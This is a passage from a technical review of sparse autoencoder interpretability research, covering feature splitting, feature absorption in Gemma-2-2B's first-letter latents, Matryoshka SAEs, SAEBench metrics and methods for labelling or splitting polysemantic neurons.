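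This happened even though the SAEs had other information to represent. The same activations also contained information about the repeated name, and the sentences used 216 names. Yet in dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, Makelov and colleagues never found more than 22 that matched individual repeated names with an F1 above 0.5. Latents for name order also resembled each other more than chance would predict across SAEs trained from different random starting points and on different samples of sentences, so overfitting to one sample or run is at most part of the reason.

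They then built an artificial case in which they knew the right answer. The data form two clouds of points in 100 dimensions, one centred on a vector μ of length 2 and the other on −μ. Every point has independent noise of variance 1 in each dimension. The natural dictionary has two latents, one for each cloud, with decoder columns along μ and −μ. An SAE with only two latents learns approximately this solution if the penalty is neither too weak nor too strong.

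Makelov and colleagues compared the best version of this two-latent solution with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents. For each latent, they drew a random vector from the same two clouds, scaled it down for the encoder row, and set it to length 1 for the decoder column. All the latents had the same bias, and for each value of λ they tuned only the scale. The random dictionary had a lower total loss at every λ they tried, up to the point where the penalty was so strong that the two-latent dictionary fired on less than 2 percent of the points. They estimated the loss for an unlimited supply of data, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. When they trained SAEs with many latents on these data, the SAEs also used many of them.

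This happens because most of the variation is noise. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 4 comes from the position of the clouds and 100 from the noise. Both columns of the two-latent dictionary lie on the line through the two centres, so they can reconstruct at most the variation along that line, which is 4 from the positions plus 1 from the noise, leaving an error of 99. With 1,000 random directions, some point partly along the noise in any given input, and using them reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

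So a large number of latents isn't evidence of an equally large number of categories. The SAE may not have failed, though, since its objective is to rebuild activations, and the noise is part of them. Makelov and colleagues similarly argue that name order, however natural it seems to us, may not belong to the best sparse description of GPT-2's internal states. The example shows that the objective can split a single category, but not how often it does so in practice, because real activations contain structure that the artificial clouds lack.

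### Looking for a basic width

Even if the objective favours ever finer latents, there may be a width at which a dictionary has found all the features and should stop growing. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with two experiments.

For the first experiment, called stitching, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They then added single latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If a latent contains information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction error falls. If it duplicates information the smaller SAE already has, the sum contains the same contribution twice and the error rises. Testing every combination would take too long, but the cosine similarity between decoder columns predicted fairly well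 whether the error would rise or fall. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and as a reconstruction latent otherwise.

Both kinds were common. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE reconstructed activations much less accurately when this phrase occurred. A small dictionary's errors therefore come from missing features as well as from latents that are too broad.

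Reconstruction latents include those produced by splitting. Leask and colleagues linked each one to the similar latents in the smaller SAE and swapped whole groups at a time. By making these swaps and adding the novel latents, they moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288, and the error fell on average at each step. Better reconstruction after a swap doesn't by itself show that the finer latents capture real distinctions, because the 1,000 random latents also improved reconstruction. Some groups didn't fit the usual picture of splitting, because a latent in the larger SAE was similar to several latents in the smaller one, as "blue square" would be to "blue" and "square".

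In the second experiment, Leask and colleagues tried to take such combinations apart by training a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder columns of one of their larger dictionaries. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each column from a few of 2,304 meta-latents, four on average. The column of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The column of a latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check that such lists were informative, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

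The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width trained directly on the model's activations. Much of a large dictionary thus consists of combinations of latents found in a smaller one. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder columns. Some of the remaining variance may be specific to Einstein rather than to any mixture of science, fame and German. The meta-SAE is also itself an SAE whose width somebody chose, so we have no more reason to treat "scientist" as atomic than "Einstein".

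Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise users to try several widths and keep the one that suits their task. They studied only two fairly small language models and no very large dictionaries. But a wider dictionary would have to avoid combining features to change their conclusion, and the coloured-shapes calculation gives little reason to expect that.

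### A causal test for a split

Many splits may still follow distinctions in the model. Leask and colleagues mention an earlier SAE with one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as plain characters. In a larger SAE, this latent split into three, one each for letters, digits and stretches that encode ordinary text. Treating these differently would help a model predict the next character. Distinguishing "l" from "L" would also help, since capital letters often start names and sentences. But the usefulness of a distinction isn't evidence that the model makes it at the layer where the SAE found it.

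An intervention could provide such evidence. For a token that starts with an uppercase L, one could subtract what latent 7657 contributes to the activations and add what latent 7112 typically contributes on lowercase tokens. One could then let the model continue and measure whether it can still spell the token and whether its predictions move towards those it makes for the lowercase version of the word. Chanin and colleagues, who were studying absorption, measured spelling as the score the model gives the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. If the split follows a distinction that the model uses, the swap should shift the predictions without changing the spelling score. As a control, one could divide the lowercase tokens arbitrarily into two groups, compute an average vector for each, and make an equally large change along the difference between them. If the split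 is real, the swap should have a clearly larger effect than this control.

Passing this test would show that the model uses the difference between "l" and "L", but not that it stores them as two separate units, because changing a general "lowercase" direction would have the same effect. We can distinguish these possibilities by comparing letters. If the vector from "L" to "l" is nearly the same as the one from "M" to "m", the model probably has one direction for case, and the SAE has combined it with each letter.

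Makelov and colleagues made this kind of comparison for names, using labelled sentences to build two dictionaries. The coarser one had separate vectors for each name and for the order of the names, while the finer one had a different vector for each name in each order. For each name in the finer dictionary, they subtracted the vector for one order from the vector for the other. Wherever the model represented both name and order, these differences were much closer in direction to the general vector for order than chance would produce. The finer dictionary could have expressed a different effect of order for every name, but it largely reproduced the coarser one. In this part of GPT-2, separate features for name and order therefore seem to match the model's representation better than a feature for every combination.

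### Counting units in the weights

Another way to look for the model's own units is to take apart its weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, instead of its activations. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input. The paper presents this approach as a possible solution to feature splitting, among other problems.

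The requirement that components add up to the weights could make a difference. An SAE can put the full direction for L into the decoder columns of both the "l" latent and the "L" latent, and its objective doesn't count this as duplication. But components of the weights have to share a fixed total. If one simple component processes every L and we divide it into two halves, the model needs both halves on every L. The split makes the decomposition worse because it increases the number of components in use.

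*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a newer version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divided 24 weight matrices into rank-1 subcomponents, each of which reads activations along one direction and writes along another. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 stayed alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. The model used an average of 205 subcomponents at each position in a text, or about 2 percent of those alive.

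A decomposition that leaves three quarters of its capacity unused hasn't necessarily found the number of units the model actually has, because unused capacity is common in SAEs too. In the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on ordinary text, between 20 and 90 percent of the latents were dead. A better test is to repeat the decomposition with several times as much capacity. If the number of live subcomponents hardly changes, it probably reflects the model. If it grows with the capacity, decomposing weights has the same problem as decomposing activations. Even a stable count would come from a model far smaller than those in general use, and the units might still not correspond to human concepts.

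### Fitting the label to the feature

Someone who only needs an accurate description can leave the feature as it is and look for a finer label. For vision models, compositional explanations build such labels by joining concepts with "and", "or" and "and not", so a neuron might be labelled "(cat and white) or dog". A search tries many of these formulas and keeps the one whose image regions best overlap the neuron's active regions, measured by intersection over union (IoU).

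Like Network Dissection, this method used to depend on images in which people had marked every concept, so no label could be finer than the annotations. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, removed this limit with a segmentation model that can mark regions for any word the user supplies. The user groups the words by granularity, for instance into bird species, colours and body parts. The search can use one group, or it can use all of them and pick the granularity that fits each neuron best. La Rosa and Gilpin also divide each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and label each range separately.

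One test compared two otherwise similar labeling methods, one with an open vocabulary and one with a fixed vocabulary, on 2,048 neurons of a network that classifies birds by species. The fixed vocabulary tended to produce labels such as "bird" and "animal", which are true of nearly every picture the network was trained on. In the strongest activation range, its average IoU was 0.029, compared with 0.077 for the open vocabulary. People who rated the labels from 1 to 5 for relevance to the task gave the fixed vocabulary 2.59 and the open vocabulary 4.30. Replacing annotated pictures of birds with annotated pictures of everyday scenes worked badly, producing labels such as "pool table" for neurons in a network trained only on birds.

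La Rosa and Gilpin labelled one neuron at different levels of detail. Searching all the groups gave the formula with the highest overlap. Restricting the search to whole birds gave a label naming species and coloured birds, and restricting it to body parts gave one naming the specific parts the neuron responds to. These labels describe the same activations, and a user may want more than one of them.

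Better labels still left most of the neurons' behaviour undescribed. An IoU of 0.077 means that the label and the neuron overlap on less than a tenth of their combined area. Some of the improvement may also come from the search itself, since a larger vocabulary contains more formulas that happen to fit the images at hand. Measuring how much would require fresh images. Users also don't fully control how fine the labels are. La Rosa and Gilpin compared labels based on human annotations of a set of scenes with labels from the segmentation model, and found that differences in granularity affected 12 percent of the concepts. For example, the people and the model distinguished "mountain" from "hill" differently.

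The labels for the two L latents need only small corrections of this kind, to "starts with lowercase l" and "starts with uppercase L". But no finer label fits the latents that divided up name order in GPT-2, because nobody has found anything in common among the sentences on which each one fires.

### When a finer feature is a failure

Chanin and colleagues don't regard the split of L as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find and either level of detail may be more useful. Someone studying capitalisation wants two latents, and someone studying spelling can count a firing of either. That works as long as the user knows about both. A person who finds only latent 7112, sees it fire on "l" in a few dozen examples and labels it "starts with L" will miss every capital L. Checking more of its firings won't reveal the mistake, since its precision is perfect.

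Finer units can also make it harder to change what a model does. Makelov and colleagues describe the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for each full combination of two names and their order. Their 216 names would require 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 latents, compared with 434 if there were one for each name in each role and one for each order. Every latent would have perfect precision for its names and order, but changing one name in a sentence would mean replacing the entire description. Real SAEs were less extreme, but those trained on ordinary text often required changing 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect, whereas the coarse dictionary built from labelled sentences required only removing one vector and adding another to change a property.

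A dictionary can also represent fine concepts without a separate latent for each, if users read latents in combination. Six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, identify all nine coloured shapes when read in pairs. Zhang and colleagues show that with d latents, taken one or two at a time, at most d + d(d − 1)/2 concepts can each have their own set of latents, or 21 concepts for six latents. They also point out that splitting can't separate every concept from its neighbours, particularly a child concept from the rest of its parent. If the child's instances surround other members of the parent in activation space, any set of ReLU latents that all fire on every instance of the child will also fire on those other members, however wide the dictionary.

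## Features that skip some cases of their concept

Gemma-2-2B can identify S as the first letter of "short". One of its SAEs has a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and it adds the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction along with the rest of what the model represents about the word. Chanin and colleagues named this pattern feature absorption. It involves a parent concept, here "starts with S", and a child concept, here the word "short", whose cases all belong to the parent. When the child's latent fires, it also adds the parent's direction, and the parent's latent does not fire.

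Absorption is harder to notice than an ordinary split. When "starts with L" splits into an uppercase and a lowercase latent, a slightly narrower label describes each one. A latent that has lost cases to absorption still seems to fit its broad label, because almost everything it fires on is an example of the concept. Its gaps depend on which other latents are in the dictionary, so nobody could predict them from its firings alone.

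### Why silence lowers the training loss

Suppose a model adds a vector u to its activations whenever the parent is present, and a vector v whenever the child is present. The two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The parent is present on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent, always together with the parent. The activation vector is therefore u on 20 percent of inputs, u + v on 5 percent, and 0 on the rest.

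Ideally, the SAE would have one latent for each vector. The parent latent would have u as both its encoder row and its decoder column, and the child latent would have v as both. On the input u + v, each latent would have an activity of 1, and the reconstruction would be exact.

In the absorbing solution, the parent latent keeps the column u, but its row becomes u − v. The child latent has the row √2 v and the column (u + v)/√2, which also has length 1. Nothing changes on the input u. On u + v, the parent latent is inactive because (u − v)·(u + v) = 1 − 1 = 0. The child latent's activity is √2, and √2 × (u + v)/√2 = u + v, so the reconstruction is still exact.

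| Input | Share of inputs | Activities with separate latents | Activities with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 0.20 | parent 1, child 0 | parent 1, child 0 |
| Parent and child | 0.05 | parent 1, child 1 | parent 0, child √2 |
| Neither | 0.75 | both 0 | both 0 |
| Average number active (L0) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average total activity (L1) | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Neither solution has any reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty alone determines which one has the lower loss, and it favours absorption however small its weight λ is. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the behaviour of the model under study. In this example, absorption leaves the parent latent's precision at 1 but lowers its recall to 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8.

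Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this result that includes the intermediate steps. They give the parent latent the row u − δv and the child latent the column v + δu, and increase δ from 0 to 1. Their proof doesn't fix the length of the columns, so the average total activity falls linearly from 0.30 to 0.25. With columns of length 1, it still falls at every step but ends at 0.27. Training can therefore move gradually to absorption without passing through a worse solution. L0 stays at 0.30 until δ reaches 1 and the parent latent turns off.

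The incentive for absorption is stronger when the child's vector is longer than the parent's. If v has length c, absorption reduces the total activity on u + v by 1 + c − √(1 + c²). This reduction is 0.59 when c is 1 and 0.90 when c is 5, so a parent that is a minor part of a strongly represented word can be absorbed with almost no added activity.

The derivation assumes that both concepts have a fixed strength, that the child never occurs without the parent, that their directions are perpendicular and that no other features interfere. It also assumes that the model represents the parent on the child's inputs. If Gemma had no active direction for S on "short", it would not be an error for the S latent to be inactive there. The derivation compares only solutions of this one form, so it doesn't prove that absorption beats every alternative.

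### Four features in a toy model

To test whether training finds the absorbing solution, Chanin and colleagues generated artificial activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an ordinary penalty on total activity. When the features occurred independently, each latent recovered one feature almost perfectly.

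They then made one of the rare features occur only together with the common one, without changing how often the rare feature occurred. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's decoder column became a mixture of both directions. The latents for the two features that stayed independent still matched them.

Further experiments relaxed the assumptions. In one, the parent's strength varied between inputs. A child latent with a fixed column can't adjust the proportion of parent to child, so the parent latent fired weakly to make up the difference, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. When parent and child both had a strength of 1, the parent latent's activity was 0.22, compared with 1 when the parent occurred alone. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not fire. Partial absorption also appeared when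 the parent was absent from 5 percent of the child's occurrences, though the parent latent still reached 0.67 when both were present.

Replacing the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents didn't help either. An SAE trained to keep only the largest activations in each batch, two per input on average, still showed clear absorption. Under this limit, leaving the parent latent off lets another latent be active, which improves the reconstruction.

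### The letter in the "short" latent

The S latent in Gemma-2-2B is latent 6510 in a layer 3 SAE. The SAE has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. The S latent detects tokens that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. Latent 1085 in the same SAE fires on variants of "short", including "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the linear probe for S, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the S latent does on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the probe's direction.

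This could be a coincidence that doesn't affect the model, so Chanin and colleagues tested it with an intervention. They gave Gemma a prompt with a few words and their first letters, followed by a word whose first letter it had to supply. They then set one latent at a time to zero at that word's position and measured the drop in the spelling score, which is the correct letter's lead over the others. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE didn't itself change the output. For "short", removing latent 1085 lowered the score by more than 6, while the effect of removing any other latent was well below 0.5.

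Removing latent 1085 also removes other information about the word, and that loss might have been what hurt spelling. As a control, Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of the latent's contribution that does not lie along the probe's "starts with S" direction. This had no significant effect, so the part of the latent that matters for spelling is the part along that direction.

A related experiment tried to change the letter Gemma would give. The researchers turned off the main latent for the correct letter and set the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its usual activity. With the best SAEs in layers 7 to 9, these edits changed the answers substantially on average, but the answers for some tokens changed completely while those for others didn't change at all. Absorption would produce this unevenness, because turning off a parent latent has no effect on a token where it is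 already inactive. However, the researchers did not report whether the unaffected tokens were the ones with absorption.

### Measuring the absorption rate

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate:

1. For each letter, find the main latents with k-sparse probing, using the same F1 threshold of 0.03 as for splits, so that ordinary splits don't count as absorption.
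2. Collect the held-out tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take 200 at random.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each latent would lower the spelling score. The estimate uses integrated gradients, which add up the score's sensitivity to a latent as its activity moves between zero and its actual value.
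4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the second-largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

They chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a range of values would work about equally well. That range is 0.5 to 3.0 for the gap between the two largest effects. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the cut-off.

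The measured absorption rate is probably too low. It counts a token only if a single latent dominates, so it misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction. It also excludes partial absorption, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive. The first step can also miss large absorbers. If a latent takes over more than about 6 percent of a letter's tokens, it can raise F1 by more than 0.03, and the procedure will then treat it as one half of a split.

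The rate also stops being a useful measure of absorption after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers. Around that point, the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, have already copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the answer appears. Changing the activations at the word then has little effect on the answer, so the rate would be close to zero no matter how much absorption there was.

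Within these limits, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the Gemma Scope dictionaries and SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate showed no obvious trend across layers, but it varied widely between letters.

### Sparsity and width

The absorption rate was higher in sparser dictionaries, as expected from the derivation. Higher absorption and more frequent splits help explain why the letter latents in these dictionaries have low recall. Raising L0 increases recall but lowers precision.

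The best L0 depends on the layer and the letter. In the second half of the model, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 50 to 100, higher than in the first half. The sparsest dictionaries were best for rare letters such as Z, while many other letters did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50. Tuning L0 for one letter may therefore make the latents for other letters worse. No SAE matched the linear probe at any setting.

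Wider dictionaries also had more absorption. A latent for "short" can absorb the letter S only if the dictionary has such a latent, and a wider dictionary has room for more latents for individual words. A narrow dictionary avoids this, but with too few latents it tends to merge correlated concepts, which is called hedging.

### A score that includes partial absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, replaced the intervention with a calculation that works at every layer. Let p be the probe's direction, with length 1. Latent i contributes aᵢ(dᵢ·p) to the reconstruction along p, where aᵢ is its activity and dᵢ its decoder column. Let M be the sum of these contributions over the main latents, and A the sum over the absorbing ones. For a token that the probe classifies correctly, the score is

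absorption = A / (A + M)

if M is smaller than the model's own activation along p, and 0 otherwise. The final result is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. (SAEBench presents it as 1 minus this average, so that higher is better.)

In the toy example where the parent latent fired at 0.22, M is 0.22. If the reconstruction is exact, A is about 0.78, so the score is 0.78. Under the original rate, this token would count as having no absorption.

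The new score may instead overstate absorption. It has an optional minimum for how closely an absorbing latent must align with the probe, but the published settings turn this off and don't limit how many latents can count. Every latent outside the main set therefore counts if its contribution along p is positive. Suppose the model's activation along p is 10, the main latents supply 8, and 20 unrelated latents supply 0.1 each by accident. The score is 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2, although no latent has absorbed anything. The score ignores negative contributions, so they don't cancel the positive ones.

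Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. For Gemma-2-2B, they found less absorption at higher L0, as Chanin and colleagues had. Accidental contributions can't easily explain this trend, since a higher L0 means more active latents and so more chances for them. Absorption also grew with width in nearly all the designs. Both metrics show the same main trends, though they probably err in opposite directions.

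The usual measures of SAE quality don't reveal absorption. Widening a dictionary improved its reconstructions and the scores that a language model gave its labels, but made absorption worse. P-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption than gated SAEs but reconstructed less well, so a researcher who compared the two only by reconstruction at a given sparsity would choose the gated SAE.

### Nested dictionaries

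Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the objective itself. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activations several times: from the first m₁ latents alone, from the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

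‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂ⱼ uses only the first mⱼ latents. The early latents have to reconstruct as much as they can without help, which favours general concepts. Later latents can add details.

The earlier example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent latent but not the child latent. On the input u + v, the error is v if the parent latent fires and u + v if it doesn't, with squared lengths of 1 and 2. Full absorption therefore adds 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 to the average squared error and reduces the penalty by only about 0.03λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 1.7. In an ordinary SAE, any positive λ is enough. Weakening the parent latent slightly would still lower the loss, so the design doesn't remove the incentive completely.

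This protection requires the parent latent to come before the child latent, with a boundary between them. If both are in the smallest dictionary, the child can still take over the parent's direction. One version of the method draws new dictionary sizes at random for each training batch, so the boundaries fall in many different places.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial features arranged in a tree. In a standard SAE, the parent latents did not activate when a child feature was present. In a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents, they did. On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption than the alternatives but left somewhat more of the variance in the activations unexplained. Its early latents are used in several reconstructions, so they can't be optimal for the full one. Bussmann and colleagues consider this drop in reconstruction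 quality minor. Training also takes somewhat longer.

Karvonen and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs and found a similar trade-off. For Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, which got only slightly worse as the SAEs got wider. They reported margins of 30 to 40 percent on absorption and one other test. At an L0 below 100, however, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs at preserving the model's predictions, and their advantage across the tests often disappeared at an L0 above 200. So the absorption found in standard SAEs is partly a result of how people train them, but no design has yet eliminated it.

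### Using absorption to recover hierarchies

If absorption happens only between parents and children, it might reveal which concepts a model arranges in a hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for the asymmetry it creates between encoder and decoder weights. In the derivation, the parent's encoder row has a negative v component that its decoder column lacks, and the child's decoder column has a u component that its encoder row lacks. As a result, each latent's row and column have a cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 1 in the ideal solution.

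The asymmetry will often be much smaller in practice. The column of the "short" latent has a similarity of only 0.12 with the probe. If the latent's column and row differed only in this component, their similarity would still be 0.99. Chanin and colleagues note that rows and columns can also differ for reasons unrelated to absorption.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, looked for hierarchies in families of nouns such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". They use the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one latent for the parent replaces the latents for its children. In their model, the family shares a direction w of length 1, and child i has the direction w + αrᵢ, where rᵢ is a component of its own. When k children are present at once, separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly, at a penalty of λk. A single latent for w has a penalty of only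 λ but leaves an error of α²k. The single latent is therefore cheaper if

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold for λ is 0.5 with two children and 0.33 with four. With one child, no λ is large enough. A token is only one word, so this theory doesn't explain why the S latent fails to activate on "short".

The researchers then examined SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model. For each family, they measured how much better the decoder columns matched the parent's direction than the children's. The differences followed the predicted ordering in families not used to develop the measure, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11 after controlling for family size. Groups of unrelated words did not show this pattern. The test on new families was important because the researchers had adopted this measure only after finding that their preregistered one depended heavily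 on family size.

The dictionaries thus contain traces of word families, but it is less clear that they show which direction is the parent. Pushing the model's activations along a parent direction at layer 6 made the category's name more likely, but pushing along a child's direction had the same median effect. *HiPACE* therefore claims a causal role only for the family as a whole.

### How far the evidence extends beyond spelling

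Nearly all measurements of absorption in language models use a task about the first letters of words. Later studies often take this task from SAEBench. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used it to compare SAEs on a version of Gemma-2-2B with half the weights in its main matrices removed, and *AbsTopK* (2025) used it to evaluate a new SAE design. Such studies don't provide independent evidence that absorption affects other concepts.

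First letters are convenient to study because it is clear which words start with a given letter, but they may be unusually prone to absorption. Every word that starts with S is a narrower case of the concept, and large dictionaries have latents for many individual words. The letter is also a small part of what a model represents about a word, which makes the incentive to absorb it especially strong. The absorption rate for letters is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for a concept such as "legal language", which has no comparable list of narrower cases.

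The trends may not hold for every model either. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M on the tests that use labelled concepts, including the absorption test. They suspect that a model this small represents spelling and similar concepts only weakly. If so, the absorption test partly measures how well the model knows spelling.

There is some evidence of absorption in concepts unrelated to spelling. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a latent for female words in an SAE with 300 latents. It fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. The derivation predicts this pattern. Together with the toy models, this example makes it unlikely that absorption is specific to spelling, but a single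 example can't show how common it is.

The noun families could provide a better estimate. For a parent such as "animal", researchers could train a probe, find the SAE's main latents for the concept, and list the animal words that the probe detects but these latents miss. They could then remove the latents for individual animals and test whether the model still answers questions that depend on the word naming an animal. The control from the "short" experiment would be essential, because removing a latent for "dog" could also remove the rest of the model's information about dogs.

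## Features that lie between concepts

Researchers call a feature ambiguous for at least four reasons. A neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as columns and foliage. A latent for rain may also carry some of the direction for umbrellas, because the two often appear together. A feature may track a quantity such as roundness, which has no clear cutoff. Or the feature may be sharp but its label vague, as with "old person", so people disagree about which inputs fit it. All four can lower precision and recall in the same way, but they call for different remedies, and learning a different dictionary of features can't fix a vague label.

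### Several unrelated concepts

The inputs that most strongly activate a polysemantic feature tend to fall into separate groups. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) used this tendency to score the neurons of ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each neuron, they collected the 50 image patches with the highest activations and converted them into vectors with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the patches into two to five groups.

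Three numbers describe the result. S measures how compact and well separated the groups are, and Q measures how closely they follow the dataset's class labels. D measures how easy the groups are to name. It is the similarity between a group and its best-matching text prompt, minus the similarity to the second-best prompt, averaged over the groups. Gupta and Kumar compared each number with a random baseline and rescaled it so that 0.5 means chance and values near 1 mean far above chance. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three rescaled numbers:

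PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

A neuron at chance on all three measures has an index of 0.125. The probability that a real neuron had a higher index than a random baseline was 0.987 in the last stage of ResNet-50 and 0.940 in the stage before it. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.599 for the last stage, apparently by mistake.) The patches of one high-scoring neuron split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage. A neuron that fired on dog faces scored lower because its groups of patches differed mainly in pose.

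S alone separated the last-stage neurons from the baseline perfectly, which is suspicious because the baseline for S is the same vectors after a random rotation, and rotation doesn't change distances. The groups should be as compact and separated as before, so S should be at chance for every neuron. The reported result must have some other source, perhaps differences between runs of the clustering algorithm.

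Q and D measure whether the groups are distinct and easy to name, but not whether they are unrelated, so a neuron for dogs whose patches group neatly by breed could score well on both. Both also rely heavily on class names, which may partly explain why the index was higher in the last stage, the one closest to the classifier's output. The ranking of neurons was also unstable. The ranking from 40 patches correlated at only 0.42 with the original ranking from 50, and the values of D from two text encoders correlated at 0.21.

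For ten high-scoring neurons, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the patch that activated the neuron most. A patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other group lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron. They take this as causal evidence that the groups are real. But the drop for the other group is odd if the neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron that responds to both columns and foliage should fire on either. Perhaps these neurons also depend on the surrounding picture, so that foliage in the middle of a building has little effect.

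*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether splitting a classifier's features improves its predictions, without naming the features. It uses QPM, an image classifier that scores each class in its last step by adding up at most five features. Many classes share each feature, so if a feature responds to both gulls and sports cars, a picture of a gull also raises the score of every sports car class that uses it.

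To split a feature, they took the correctly classified training images of its classes and recorded how much of each channel in the earlier layers was active. They reduced each record to one number, using a projection that separates the classes as well as possible, and fitted mixtures of bell curves to these numbers. The number of curves, m, was the one that minimised

BIC(m) = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L

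where n is the number of images and L is the likelihood of the data under the mixture. The first term penalises extra curves and the second rewards a better fit. Each curve counts as one concept, and a class keeps only the concepts that its own images show. This gave an average of 2.6 concepts per feature for a classifier of bird species and 4.9 for one trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

The test used conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of classes that contains the right one with a guaranteed frequency. Small false activations on unlikely classes make these sets larger. On ImageNet, with a guarantee of 88 percent, splitting reduced the sets to 66 percent of their original size. Norrenbrock and colleagues also trained classifiers on birds and cars together. Many features were used for both, but after splitting, every concept belonged only to birds or only to cars.

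The separation of birds from cars is weak evidence that a feature responds to different things in each. The projection picks out differences between classes, so it would probably separate birds from cars even if the feature responded to something they share. Norrenbrock and colleagues consider colour the only plausible shared concept, and they rule it out because cars of one model come in many colours.

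Smaller prediction sets don't show that a feature's concepts are unrelated, either. Splitting a feature for "beak" into hooked and straight beaks would also remove false activations, although "beak" is a single concept. A much simpler method grouped similar classes until each feature had two groups on average. On the measure most sensitive to false activations, it improved results nearly as much as MonoQPM for birds and more for cars. Unlike MonoQPM, it made the predicted probabilities for birds slightly less accurate.

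In language, words with several senses provide ready-made test cases. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of contexts that share a word, either in the same sense or in different senses, like the two meanings of "bank". It compared the most active latent in each context, which should be the same for same-sense pairs and different for different-sense pairs. The same-sense pairs are an important control, since an SAE that activated a random latent each time would pass the different-sense pairs. SAEs designed for a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity did not necessarily distinguish senses better.

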